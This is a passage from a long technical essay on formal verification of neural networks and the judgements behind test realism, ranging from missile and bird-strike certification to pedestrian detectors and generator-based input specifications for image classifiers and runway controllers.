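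His book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) follows this disagreement through several communities, including mathematicians, logicians and computer security specialists, and finds that they hold different standards of proof. The historian Haigh, in *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, admires the book but did not recognise his own training in it. As a student in Manchester in the 1990s, he learned to write formal specifications to work out what a system should do, and proof was at best a means to that end. Smith's criticism of proofs matters less for people trained this way, because they used the formal text mainly to examine the model.

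### Publishing the assumptions

Reviewing MacKenzie's book in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (Times Higher Education 2002), Richard Clayton wrote that fifty years of work had produced almost nothing of practical use. He thought the 1979 paper still rang true, and dismissed Fetzer's argument as philosophers dancing on pinheads. His verdict on verification was harsh, and it has aged badly. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel. (A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware.)

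The seL4 project publishes the assumptions of its proof, including that the hardware works as documented. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the project's leaders, what the team still tests. Klein listed code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified kernel configurations, the kernel's speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. The team also tests verified code to confirm that the interface does what people intended. This checks the specification, and it would have caught Smith's factoring program.

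The claim made for a recent processor proof is similarly limited. According to Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox*, the universities of Oxford and Cambridge and the company lowRISC checked that a processor called CHERIoT-Ibex performs the same memory operations as its formal specification for any stream of instructions. A buyer can see from this description that the claim concerns memory operations, whereas VIPER's buyers could not tell from the phrase "proven correct" what had been proved.

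Publishing an assumption lets other people know what to test, though the assumption may still be false. Most of the seL4 assumptions are well suited to testing because they concern code and hardware that engineers can examine. It is harder to decide whether a test represents normal use, and sociologists of testing have studied how people make that decision.

### What carries over to neural networks

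De Millo and colleagues were wrong about automatic verifiers, as neural networks show especially clearly. The winning tool in the 2026 competition returned 1,982 proofs without anyone reading them. Retraining a network invalidates its old proof, as De Millo and colleagues would have expected, but a new proof takes minutes for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu.

Their worry about blind faith is harder to dismiss. LCF-style systems build every theorem through a small core, whereas most neural network verifiers only report a verdict. A verdict alone meets neither of MacKenzie's standards, because it comes without a formal derivation or an argument that a mathematician could read. Mathematicians can read the published argument that the verifier's method is sound, but they still have to trust the program that implements it. The competition partly makes up for this, since one team's tool can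 expose another's false proof. This is somewhat like the case of the two groups of topologists, except that the tools exchange counterexamples.

Rounding is another reason a computer's output can differ from the model's. Pollard (2021) points out in *When Does a Bit Matter?* that the floating-point arithmetic computers use only approximates real arithmetic. The earlier two-input network has score s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When x₁ = 1, the score is provably above zero for every positive x₂. If x₂ = 0.00000001, the true score is 0.00000002, so the class should be "positive". But a computer that uses 32-bit numbers, a common choice for neural networks, rounds both the sum and the difference to exactly 1, so it computes a score of 0 and returns "negative".

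Kai Jia and Martin Rinard have shown that an attacker can search image classifiers for such cases and find wrong answers inside a region that a verifier has declared safe. Engineers can, however, prove that rounding won't cause these errors, because published standards define how computers round. They can calculate a limit on the rounding error and require the score to exceed zero by more than that limit. The earlier proof for a box of sensor readings still holds, because the lowest score in the box is 0.2 and the rounding error is below one millionth. Engineers have no comparable way to calculate a limit on the error of a wet sensor.

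Smith's objection applies more strongly to networks that interpret images, because no written definition gives the correct answer for every image. A railway's pay rules may fill volumes, but somebody wrote them and can explain them. When the factoring program returned 1 and 14, anyone who understood factoring could see which condition was missing. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the developers know the right answer for that picture, but they can only add it to the data, because they cannot write a condition that excludes all similar mistakes.

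The 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues describes a near precedent, numerical methods that engineers used to build aircraft and drill oil wells although nobody could state the conditions under which they worked. One was Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a way of reordering large systems of equations. People used it for years, knowing only from experience that it worked better than the original Cuthill-McKee method, before a mathematician proved its advantage. The proof was possible because the task has a mathematical definition, which nobody has for recognising a pedestrian.

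The missing definition also makes it hard to keep the specification independent of the program. Engineers can compare the collision-avoidance networks with the original lookup table, but for an image classifier, the training data and the reference points of the proof both come from labelled pictures. This makes Wing's question about trusting D harder to answer, because even a perfect description of which images will occur would not include their correct labels.

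## Who decides what counts as normal operation?

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the technology will behave in use much as it did in the test. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that people who make this assumption must judge the test and real use to be similar in the relevant respects. No test matches real use in every respect, so somebody has to decide which differences don't matter, and other people can dispute that decision.

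Robustness proofs still depend on human judgement about what counts as normal operation. A proof covers only the inputs in a specified set X, so people have to judge whether its guarantee extends to the inputs the system meets in use.

People can dispute failed tests as well as successful ones. In *The Golem at Large*, a book of case studies, Pinch and Harry Collins apply an argument called the experimenter's regress to technology. People need a good test to find out whether a machine works, but if they disagree about whether it works, they may also disagree about which tests are good, because each side trusts the tests that give the result it expects. Supporters can then blame a failure on the test, and critics can say that a test the machine passed was too easy.

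### Missiles that nobody could test in war

Donald MacKenzie, who also wrote the account of VIPER, studied a dispute over the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The US Air Force tested them by firing them west from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union.

Critics thought the direction of the test flights mattered. The missiles steered by measuring their own acceleration, but the instruments that do this cannot detect gravity, so the guidance computer relied on a model of the gravitational field. Engineers could use the Pacific tests to correct errors in the model along that route, but different errors over the Arctic might push every missile off target in the same direction. Critics also pointed out that crews took a test missile out of its silo, shipped it to California and fitted it with instruments.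 Defenders replied that they had mapped gravity well enough to calculate its effect on any route, which shifted the dispute from the flights to those calculations.

People's doubts about the missiles' accuracy were related to their positions. Barry Goldwater, who supported bombers, made it an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. MacKenzie described a "certainty trough", in which people who produce technical knowledge are often less sure of it than people who only use it, and opponents of the technology doubt it most. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, objects that a single curve is misleading because doubts also depend on which policy or branch of the military someone supports. If verification follows MacKenzie's pattern, the engineers who wrote an input specification will trust it less than the managers who quote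 the proof do.

In a later case, involving missile defence, a seemingly harmless difference between the tests and real use turned out to matter. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes attempts to hit a dummy warhead in space. In a typical test, the defenders knew what kind of target to expect, and when and from where it would arrive. Most tests had no decoys or had ones that were easy to tell from the warhead. All four attempts made in 2001 and most of 2002 hit the target, but the next one, in December 2002, failed because vibration had broken a pin in an electronic circuit. Earlier flights had not revealed this weakness because they carried foam that reduced the vibration.

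Spinardi argues that such tests have two conflicting purposes. Developers learn most from difficult tests, but the tests also have to convince politicians and the public, who see a failure as bad news. After three failures in a row, a review team recommended making successful missions the highest priority, and the programme restarted with simpler tests.

The disagreement about realism continued after a successful interception in May 2017, which the head of the missile defence agency said had replicated an operational scenario. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) objected that the scenario, which seemed to be an attack on Alaska, was unlikely and that the agency appeared to have simplified the conditions. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the agency had placed a radar on Wake Island specifically for the test. Its spokesman declined to say whether the decoys resembled those it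 expected in an attack, so outsiders could not judge whether they were realistic.

### Firing birds into jet engines

Aircraft engines are a better comparison for most learned systems because people can check the tests against real incidents. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new engine, engineers run it at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) explains why it is hard to say what a successful test implies.

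The engine must take in a single large bird without catching fire, throwing blade fragments through its housing or becoming impossible to shut down. After a volley of smaller birds, it must keep running for at least five minutes and lose no more than a quarter of its power. The table compares the conditions Downer describes with real strikes and with critics' objections.

| | Certification test | Real strikes and objections |
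|---|---|---|
| Flocks | Eight birds of 1.5 pounds, or sixteen of 3 ounces | One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway, another over 200 gulls |
| Large birds | One bird of 4 pounds (8 for very large engines) | Geese, swans and storks also fly in flocks |
| Species | Any bird of the right weight, often a chicken | Birds of equal weight differ in shape and density |
| Speed | 200 knots | Aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude |

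The choice of species can matter, because engineers have found that small changes in a bird's volume or density can affect how much of it each blade cuts through. After an engine sucked in a cormorant in 2004 and was extensively damaged, the airline's spokesperson described the bird as "chunkier, meatier" and bonier than others, though an airline has an interest in calling a bird unusual.

The argument about speed is more technical. Engines are expensive, so the FAA tries to recreate the worst case instead of testing many typical ones. It argues that 200 knots is a harsher test than 250 because at that speed the blade is more likely to take the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association calls this an unproven assumption. According to Downer, both sides rely on assumptions that nobody has tested or could test.

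He probably goes too far in calling them untestable. The cannons can fire a bird at 250 knots, so engineers could try both speeds on a particular engine. The trials would be expensive because each could destroy an engine, and the result might not apply to a different blade design, but they could still be done.

For a neural network, verification could remove the need to know in advance which speed is worst. If speed is an input, a verifier can cover every value from 200 to 250 knots. The engineers would still have to justify the limits of that range and the choice of bird.

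In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), Downer asks who makes these judgements. The FAA delegates much of the certification work to engineers employed by the manufacturers, because they know the aircraft better than its own staff do. In 1980 there were about three such engineers for each member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were eleven. An internal review found that the FAA had delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of the test plans for the Boeing 747-400's advanced computer systems.

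Delegation gives the regulator expertise it could not otherwise afford, but the people who judge whether a test is realistic then usually work for the company that wants to pass it. Downer concludes that the FAA in effect assesses whether it can trust the aircraft's builders, instead of the aircraft itself.

### Reliability from experience

Despite these doubts about the tests, airliners are extremely safe. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer writes that accident rates imply critical systems average more than a billion hours between failures. He argues that tests and models cannot account for such reliability, because engineers would have to anticipate events so rare that nobody may ever have seen them.

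Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion hours is far beyond ordinary testing. If failures occur at a constant rate, 95% confidence requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

His explanation, which he also develops in the book *Rational accidents* (2023), is that manufacturers kept their designs stable for decades and investigated failures and near misses. Each investigation taught them something their tests had missed, and the lesson still applied to the next aircraft because it was similar. He accepts that formal analysis and oversight are vital, but thinks they stop being sufficient well before a system reaches this level of reliability.

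The argument about the limits of testing is persuasive, but the evidence does not show how much experience and formal assessment each contributed. The industry used both throughout, and assessment may have prevented accidents that nobody can count. Relying on experience also has a drawback, because some of the lessons came from crashes.

Neural networks fit this history poorly because developers can retrain a network every few weeks, and retraining may change its behaviour on inputs that the old version handled correctly. A million safe hours with the old network are evidence about the new one only if the two are similar enough. Downer notes that aviation regulators demand less scrutiny for a "light modification" of an old design than for a new one but cannot define the difference perfectly. Counting the weights that changed would not show whether a retrained network is a light modification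 or a new design, because a small change in many weights can matter less than a large change in a few.

Verification could help with part of this problem, because an engineer can prove that two versions of a network give the same answer, or nearly the same scores, on every input in a set X. Experience with the old version then applies to the new one on those inputs, provided the conditions of use have not changed. Outside X, the engineer still has to judge whether the two versions are similar.

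### What the data stand for

In a related criticism of machine learning, Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019) described five "traps" for computer scientists who try to build fairness into algorithms. Two of them also apply to input specifications. The portability trap is moving a solution to a different social setting without checking that it still fits. The formalism trap is expecting a mathematical definition to capture all of a concept such as fairness, whose meaning depends on context and which people can reasonably dispute.

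An input specification is easy to reuse in a new setting because it is only a text. A developer who sells a traffic-sign reader in a second country can reuse the proof along with the network, even though the earlier classifier was 15 percentage points less accurate on Chinese signs than on German ones. The formalism trap is less of a danger for sensor ranges, because engineers agree on what a foot or a degree is, than for a word such as "pedestrian", which could include a child on a scooter or someone lying in the road. A proof needs a definition, but road users may not agree with the one its authors chose.

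Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2021) made a similar criticism of benchmarks. They argued that researchers treat a few influential data sets, such as ImageNet, a collection of images, as measures of general ability, although somebody selected the particular tasks and examples in each. No finite collection can represent everything a general system might encounter, so they recommended using benchmarks to support narrower claims. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in their definitions, tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from them.

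The data sets used in verification also reflect people's choices. The images in CIFAR-10 came from web searches, and paid students decided which to keep. They were told to reject drawings and to accept a picture only if it showed one prominent example of the object. A certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't cover pictures with two cats or a cat the students could not clearly recognise. US Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits in MNIST. Its designers mixed the two groups' digits because the employees' were cleaner and easier to recognise.

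Such choices can measurably affect accuracy. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. The drop largely disappeared when the researchers kept only the images that labellers had most consistently matched to the class. The level of agreement required among labellers therefore affected accuracy about as much as moving the sign reader from Germany to China.

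Labellers often have little say in what the labels mean. Milagros Miceli and colleagues (2020) used observation and interviews to study two image-labelling companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria. They found that clients defined the categories and managers enforced them, while workers' own interpretations mattered less. Two companies cannot represent the industry, but the finding shows that labellers may agree because they all follow the same instruction, so their agreement is not always independent evidence.

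### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its camera system detects pedestrians. Nobody can define all images of pedestrians, so its engineers write a program, render, that adds a computer-generated walking figure to photographs of streets. They choose this input set:

X = {render(b, h, d, w) : 0.8 ≤ h ≤ 2.0, 10 ≤ d ≤ 40, w is permitted}.

Here b is one of the recorded streets, h and d are the figure's height and distance in metres, and w is the combination of light and weather, limited to dry days, rainy days and dry nights. Suppose a verifier proves that the system detects the figure in every image in X.

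The proof does not cover rain at night or people in wheelchairs. Anyone who reads the list of permitted conditions can see that rain at night is missing. The omission of people in wheelchairs is harder to find because the height range includes seated people. Only someone who examines the render function will discover that it always draws a walking figure.

Suppose that 3% of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in night rain, and that 0.5% are with wheelchair users, in any weather. (Both numbers are invented.) If the two are independent, a million encounters include 30,000 in night rain and 5,000 with wheelchair users, with 150 in both groups. The proof leaves out 34,850 encounters, or about 3.5%. Even if render were perfectly realistic for the rest, the proof would guarantee only that the system misses at most about 3.5% of pedestrians. For wheelchair users, the limit would be 100%,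 because the proof leaves out all of them.

If the system misses one wheelchair user in five, that adds 1,000 misses, or 0.1% of all encounters. A company that looks only at the overall rate might accept this, but a wheelchair user would not. They can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a low average can excuse a high miss rate for a small group. The reference class problem is therefore about fairness as well as evidence.

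The engineers could have collected the missing evidence, so the omission is mostly a decision about money and time. As in the earlier check of whether inputs fall inside X, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support a 1% limit on the miss rate. In ordinary traffic, it would take about 60,000 encounters with pedestrians to include 300 with wheelchair users, and two million to include 300 with wheelchair users in night rain. Paying volunteers to cross a test track 300 times would be much faster, though someone would then have to judge whether the track resembles a street.

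The upper limit on distance also depends on both physics and a choice. A car travelling at 70 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes hard on a dry road needs about 37 metres to stop, so a limit of 40 metres is enough. On a wet road with little grip, it may need 57 metres. Engineers can calculate these distances, but physics does not determine how fast a car should go in a residential street. The table separates the technical questions from the others.

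| Decision | Technical question | Question of value or cost | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw only walking figures | Can the program draw a wheelchair realistically? | Is it worth paying to record wheelchair users? | Wheelchair users |
| Leave out night rain | How well can the camera see in it? | May the car drive itself in conditions without a proof? | Pedestrians in rainy cities, insurers |
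| Stop at 40 metres | How far does the car travel before it stops? | How fast may it go? | Residents, other drivers |
| Report only the overall miss rate | How many encounters are needed to estimate it? | May a small group face a higher risk? | Members of that group, regulators |

The manufacturer's engineers would probably make all four decisions, because they know the camera and the program. The company might record the weather limits in an operational design domain, the documented conditions in which the system is meant to work. Most of the people in the last column are not the company's customers and would have no reason to see that document before an accident. Noortje Marres studied trials of intelligent vehicles on public roads in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. According to *Put to the test*, an introduction to the journal issue that includes her study, she argues that such trials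 can test society as well as the vehicles and road users they were meant to evaluate.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. People do this every day, so the designers' assumption about where pedestrians walk was wrong for ordinary traffic.

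Adding more data may not correct such an assumption. Jutta Treviranus, who works on inclusive design in Toronto, has described testing several models for autonomous vehicles on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. All the models would have driven into her. After training on more images of wheelchair users, they produced the same result with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchair users face the way they are going. Her account is informal and has no published measurements, but it suggests that the carmaker could add a standard wheelchair to its program and still leave out some wheelchair users.

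### Contestable decisions and arbitrary ones

Evidence can show that one judgement of similarity is better than another, even when people dispute it. Sociologists of testing are sometimes read as denying this, but their cases don't support that reading. Engineers found the broken pin in the missile interceptor and explained why the foam had hidden the weakness, so the earlier judgement that the foam did not matter was wrong. Likewise, someone who claims that night rain makes no difference to a camera can test the claim by comparing images taken with and without it.

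Evidence cannot settle every part of a dispute. Recordings can show how often the detector misses wheelchair users, but someone still has to decide how many misses are acceptable. That decision need not be arbitrary, because people can give reasons for it and those affected can respond.

Formal verification makes the engineers' assumptions easier to criticise. They had to write down the permitted weather to run the verifier, so a critic can point to the missing combination. If they had instead tested the detector on 10,000 photographs and reported 99% accuracy, they would have made the same judgements about weather and wheelchairs, perhaps without noticing. A critic would have to look through the photographs to find out what was missing, and companies often keep such collections private.

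The advantage is smaller when a program or a trained network defines part of the set. The carmaker could publish the full formula for X without revealing that render draws only people who walk. If it also published a few hundred of the generated images, a disability organisation could quickly notice this, since checking the images takes no mathematical training.

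## Can a generative model supply the input specification?

The carmaker's engineers could write `render` because they knew how to draw a pedestrian into a street photograph. It may be impossible to write such a program for snow on a windscreen or the light at dusk. A generative model can instead learn from examples how these conditions change an image. The model then replaces the formula in the input specification, and the verifier checks every image the model can produce within stated limits.

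### From pairs of images to a proof

The method has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of images that show the same thing before and after a change, such as one street in dry weather and in snow.
2. Train a generator g(x, z) that takes an original image x and a few numbers z, called latent variables, and returns a changed image. Different values of z should produce different versions of the change, such as more or less snow.
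3. Choose a bound δ on z. The input set for x is then X = {g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.
4. Join the generator to the classifier f, so that the images from g become the inputs of f. With x fixed, the result is one larger network whose only input is z.
5. Run a verifier to prove that f(g(x, z)) is the correct class for every z within the bound.

The wildfire project also put an extra layer in front of its detector, but there engineers wrote most of the layer by hand.

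The two-input network shows what such a proof covers. Suppose rain lowers the second sensor's reading, and engineers record pairs of dry and wet readings in light rain, when the reading never falls by more than 0.3. A generator trained on these pairs might learn g(x, z) = (x₁, x₂ − 0.3z), with z between 0 and 1. At (1, 0.5) the score becomes

ReLU(1.5 − 0.3z) − ReLU(0.5 + 0.3z) = 1 − 0.6z,

which is at least 0.4, so the network provably returns "positive" for every reading in the set. Heavy rain that turns 0.5 into −0.1 corresponds to z = 2. That is outside the bound, and the network would return "negative".

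### What makes a learned set good?

Wong and Kolter (2020) developed the first three steps in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, to make classifiers robust to changes that no formula describes. Their conditional variational autoencoder consists of three networks. The encoder receives an original image and its changed version, and summarises the change as z. The decoder, which later serves as the generator, rebuilds the changed image from z and the original. The third network predicts a normal distribution for z from the original alone, and training penalises the encoder for departing from this distribution. After training, the distribution therefore provides plausible values of z without a changed image.

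"Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning" proposes two criteria for a good set. The "necessary subset" criterion requires that, for a real pair of original and changed images, the set contain an image close to the changed one. The "sufficient likelihood" criterion requires the generator to give real changed images a high probability when its latent input z is drawn at random.

The set of all possible images meets the first criterion, since it includes every real image. But it is useless as a specification, because no useful classifier could give every possible image the same class. The second criterion discourages such sets, because a generator that spreads its probability over all images leaves very little for the real ones. It still allows a few absurd images, and even one can prevent a proof.

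Wong and Kolter prove that their training method leads to both properties. If training reduces the reconstruction error and the penalty below certain limits, some z within a known radius reconstructs the changed image with a bounded error. They add that autoencoders may not reach these limits in practice. The theorems also assume low training error on the kind of pairs collected, so they don't apply to other kinds of change.

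In one experiment, Wong and Kolter trained a generator on CIFAR-10 images with 12 artificial corruptions, such as fog and blur. They used the data to choose bounds on z of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contained 25%, 50% and 75% of the latent values. At the largest bound, an attack that searched for harmful values of z reduced accuracy to 10.1% for an ordinary classifier and 55.6% for one trained against the learned set. These attack results don't prove robustness, so Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing to obtain certificates.

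They also used real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the materials in a scene. Under the worst lighting the attack could find at the largest bound, accuracy was 35.4% with training against the learned set and 27.1% with training directly on the photographs.

### Proofs through a generator

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) added the last two steps in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, using generators of the same kind with eight latent variables. Their main difficulty was the generator's final layer. Image generators often end with a sigmoid function, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v), which keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. An MNIST generator needs 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 generator needs 3,072.

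Case splitting is exact for a ReLU but not for a sigmoid, which is curved, so verifiers enclose the sigmoid between straight lines. Suppose the sigmoid's input v ranges from −4 to 4. A line that starts on the curve at v = −4 and touches it again further right is a valid upper bound, but at v = −2 it allows a brightness of 0.31, when the true value is 0.12. The verifier may then report a counterexample with a pixel the generator could never produce. Earlier verifiers drew these lines only once, so they could not rule out such false counterexamples.

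Wu and colleagues' verifier can improve the lines. When it finds a counterexample, it compares each brightness with the true sigmoid value. If they all match, the counterexample is real. Otherwise it adds a limit made of two straight segments that meet the curve at the point where the values differ, here v = −2, and tries again. Each new limit creates more cases, so the verifier adds at most 30 in the first round and doubles that maximum each round after. Wing suggested the same kind of loop for improving a specification, but this one improves only the calculation and doesn't change the input set.

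To measure the gain, they searched for the largest δ they could prove for each of 100 test images, using shear (a slant) on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10. Over ten combinations of generator and classifier, the average δ was 5 to 13% larger than with a verifier that split ReLUs but set its linear bounds on the sigmoid only once. The proofs took 2 to 18 times as long. The improvement is modest, but the other verifier had no way left to improve its own result.

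They then tested ordinary classifiers against ten kinds of change. The table shows for how many of 100 correctly classified images they proved robustness within 20 minutes.

| Data set and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
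| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image without a proof may still be robust. It is also hard to say what a proof at δ = 0.5 covers, because the bound is not measured in degrees or fog density. The generator also rescales the bound for each image, so the rows are not comparable.

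The bounds are small relative to the latent distribution. After rescaling, the eight latent variables should follow a standard normal distribution, so all eight would lie within 0.5 of zero only about 0.05% of the time. This figure may understate the coverage, because a generator may use only one of the eight for something as simple as rotation, and a single variable lies within 0.5 of zero 38% of the time. Wong and Kolter avoid this uncertainty by choosing the bound from the data.

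The experiments also fall short of the "real-world distribution shifts" in the paper's title. Wu and colleagues made the changed images with code, for example by rotating digits up to 60 degrees either way. This is a reasonable way to test a verifier, but it doesn't show that a generator can learn the effects of real fog. The classifiers were small too, with at most 192 hidden neurons for MNIST.

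A comparison of training methods is more informative, because it shows that training against pixel attacks helped somewhat with shear, but training for shear itself helped more. At δ = 0.1, a network with ordinary training was proved robust to shear on 62.4% of 500 MNIST images. Training against pixel attacks raised the share to 73.8%, and training on images from a learned model of shear raised it to 86.6%.

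### An aircraft on a runway

A generator can also stand in for a camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. From each image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

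Nobody can write down which pixel values look like a runway, so Katz and colleagues trained a generator to produce the view from the wing, given p, θ and two latent variables. The latent variables are meant to capture how images at the same p and θ differ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

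Unlike a classifier, the controller influences its own later inputs, so a proof about one image is not enough. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values. The researchers then used the equations of motion to determine which cells the aircraft could reach next, and followed these transitions to find every cell from which it might leave the runway.

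An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error provably stays on the runway. If it starts within 10 metres of the centre line and within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. Both proofs hold for every image the generator can produce.

The images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists further simplifications. The researchers reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

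An earlier attempt at a small generator produced only images of the gaps between the centre-line dashes, a common failure in which a generator learns just part of the variety in its data. A proof based on it would have been valid but would not have covered views with a dash.

Katz and colleagues found strange artefacts in images from the edges of the latent range, so they reduced the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8. The proof therefore no longer covered 36% of the latent values. To check whether this also excluded realistic images, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce, and found that the narrower range changed this distance little. But they had used the same images to train the generator, so the check may have been too favourable.

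### Better generators for emergency braking

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later compared such generators with images kept out of training. They propose instead a world model that generates the image a camera would record in a given state. Proposals for advanced AI use the term "world model" for much broader models. In this one, the state determines the scene's geometry, and latent variables change its appearance. Each latent variable is a physical quantity, such as one describing the lighting, so an engineer can read the bounds on these variables as a list of conditions.

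On the taxiing images, a world model about the size of the smaller of the two older generators had a typical error per pixel of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for both older generators. The similarity score in the table is 1 for identical images. Akinwande and colleagues ran their verifier on a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, dividing the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They did not repeat the taxiing proof with the world model.

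| Version | Similarity to held-out images | Cells proved safe | Cells with an unsafe case | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, older generator | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first row shows a clear advance in verification, because Cai and colleagues had left 38% of those cells unresolved. But it concerns a generator that gets the average brightness right and loses most of the structure of the scene. The result for the more faithful generator is incomplete, mainly because the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. To make the proof practical, they also replaced the controller's original distance estimator, which was more than twice as accurate as the replacement but much slower to verify.

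Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces. Their held-out images also came from a simulator, so the similarity score measures how well the world model imitates the simulator. Someone would still have to compare the simulator with a real camera.

### Formulas that people can read

Formulas remain a good choice for simple changes. Rotating an image by an angle α moves the brightness at each point (a, b) to

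(a cos α − b sin α, a sin α + b cos α).

An engineer who reads "α between −10 and 10 degrees" knows which rotations the proof covers. If the range is wide enough to turn a 6 upside down, anyone can see that the 6 becomes a 9 and the network should no longer give the original answer. It's harder to notice when a learned generator changes what an image shows, because someone has to find a value of z that does it.

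A learned set can also be inaccurate where a formula would be exact. Wong and Kolter rotated, shifted and skewed digits by formula and trained a generator on the results, but the generator reproduced the test images only approximately.

Formulas, however, leave out much of what happens in real scenes. The earlier fog formula blends every pixel with the same amount of grey, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A generator trained on photographs taken in fog could learn this. A generator whose latent variables represent physical quantities, such as the sun's height, combines some of the advantages of both approaches. Readers can understand the bounds on those variables, but someone still has to check that the images generated for "low sun" look like scenes in low sun.

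### Does the method only move trust to the generator?

One objection is that the engineer now has to trust another neural network, the generator, instead of the classifier. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but reply that a failed proof is still useful because people can judge from the counterexample whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps when the generator produces unrealistic images but, as with Wing's refinement loop, not when it leaves out real ones.

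If the generator lacks realism, some of its images could never occur, and the verifier may reject a classifier that works well in practice. If it lacks coverage, the set of generated images leaves out real inputs, and the proof may give false confidence. Coverage therefore matters more for safety. Improving realism can reduce coverage, since narrowing the latent range to remove unrealistic images may also remove real ones.

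Engineers can check realism by looking at generated images or by measuring how close each one is to some real image. To check coverage, they take real images kept out of training and find the generated image nearest to each. The distance is almost never zero. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Ordinary sensor noise is enough to move a real image off that surface, so strictly speaking the proof covers hardly any real images.

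Verifying a small ball around every generated image can close this gap. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of change in future work. The input set becomes

X = {x′ : ‖x′ − g(x, z)‖ ≤ r for some z within the bound}.

In the rain example, the lowest score was 0.4. Changing each input by at most r lowers the two-input network's score by at most 2r, so the proof also holds for every reading within 0.19 of a generated one. The share of held-out readings within that distance is a direct estimate of the proportion of real readings the proof covers.

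Comparing how the controller behaves on real and generated images is a more useful test of a generative model than measuring average pixel error. A distant pedestrian may fill only a few pixels, so a generator that leaves the pedestrian out can still have a low average error. Katz and colleagues compared images from a simulator with generated ones, and the controller's estimates and the aircraft's paths were similar for both.

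All these measurements depend on where the held-out images come from. If the held-out wet readings all come from light rain, they are no evidence about heavy rain, even if every one lies within 0.19 of a generated reading. Raising the bound to z = 2 would make the generator produce a reading of −0.1, but only by extending the pattern it learned from light rain. A soaked sensor might instead stop responding or give random values, and finding out requires testing one.

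Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes the work with Wu as a chapter. In another chapter, he writes that assumptions about which types of shift can occur are often hard to justify and impossible to test. That is too pessimistic about any particular condition, because engineers can record it, but it is more convincing about the list of conditions, since no test can show that the list is complete.

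This approach requires trusting the generator, but it can still be an improvement. Testing whether a generator covers the images from a certain camera is easier than testing whether a classifier is right about all of them, because the first test needs no labels and the verifier can search for the generated image nearest to a given one. A generator is also more independent of the classifier than an activation pattern taken from the classifier itself. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, trained their generator on images alone and never adjusted it to suit the controller or the verifier.

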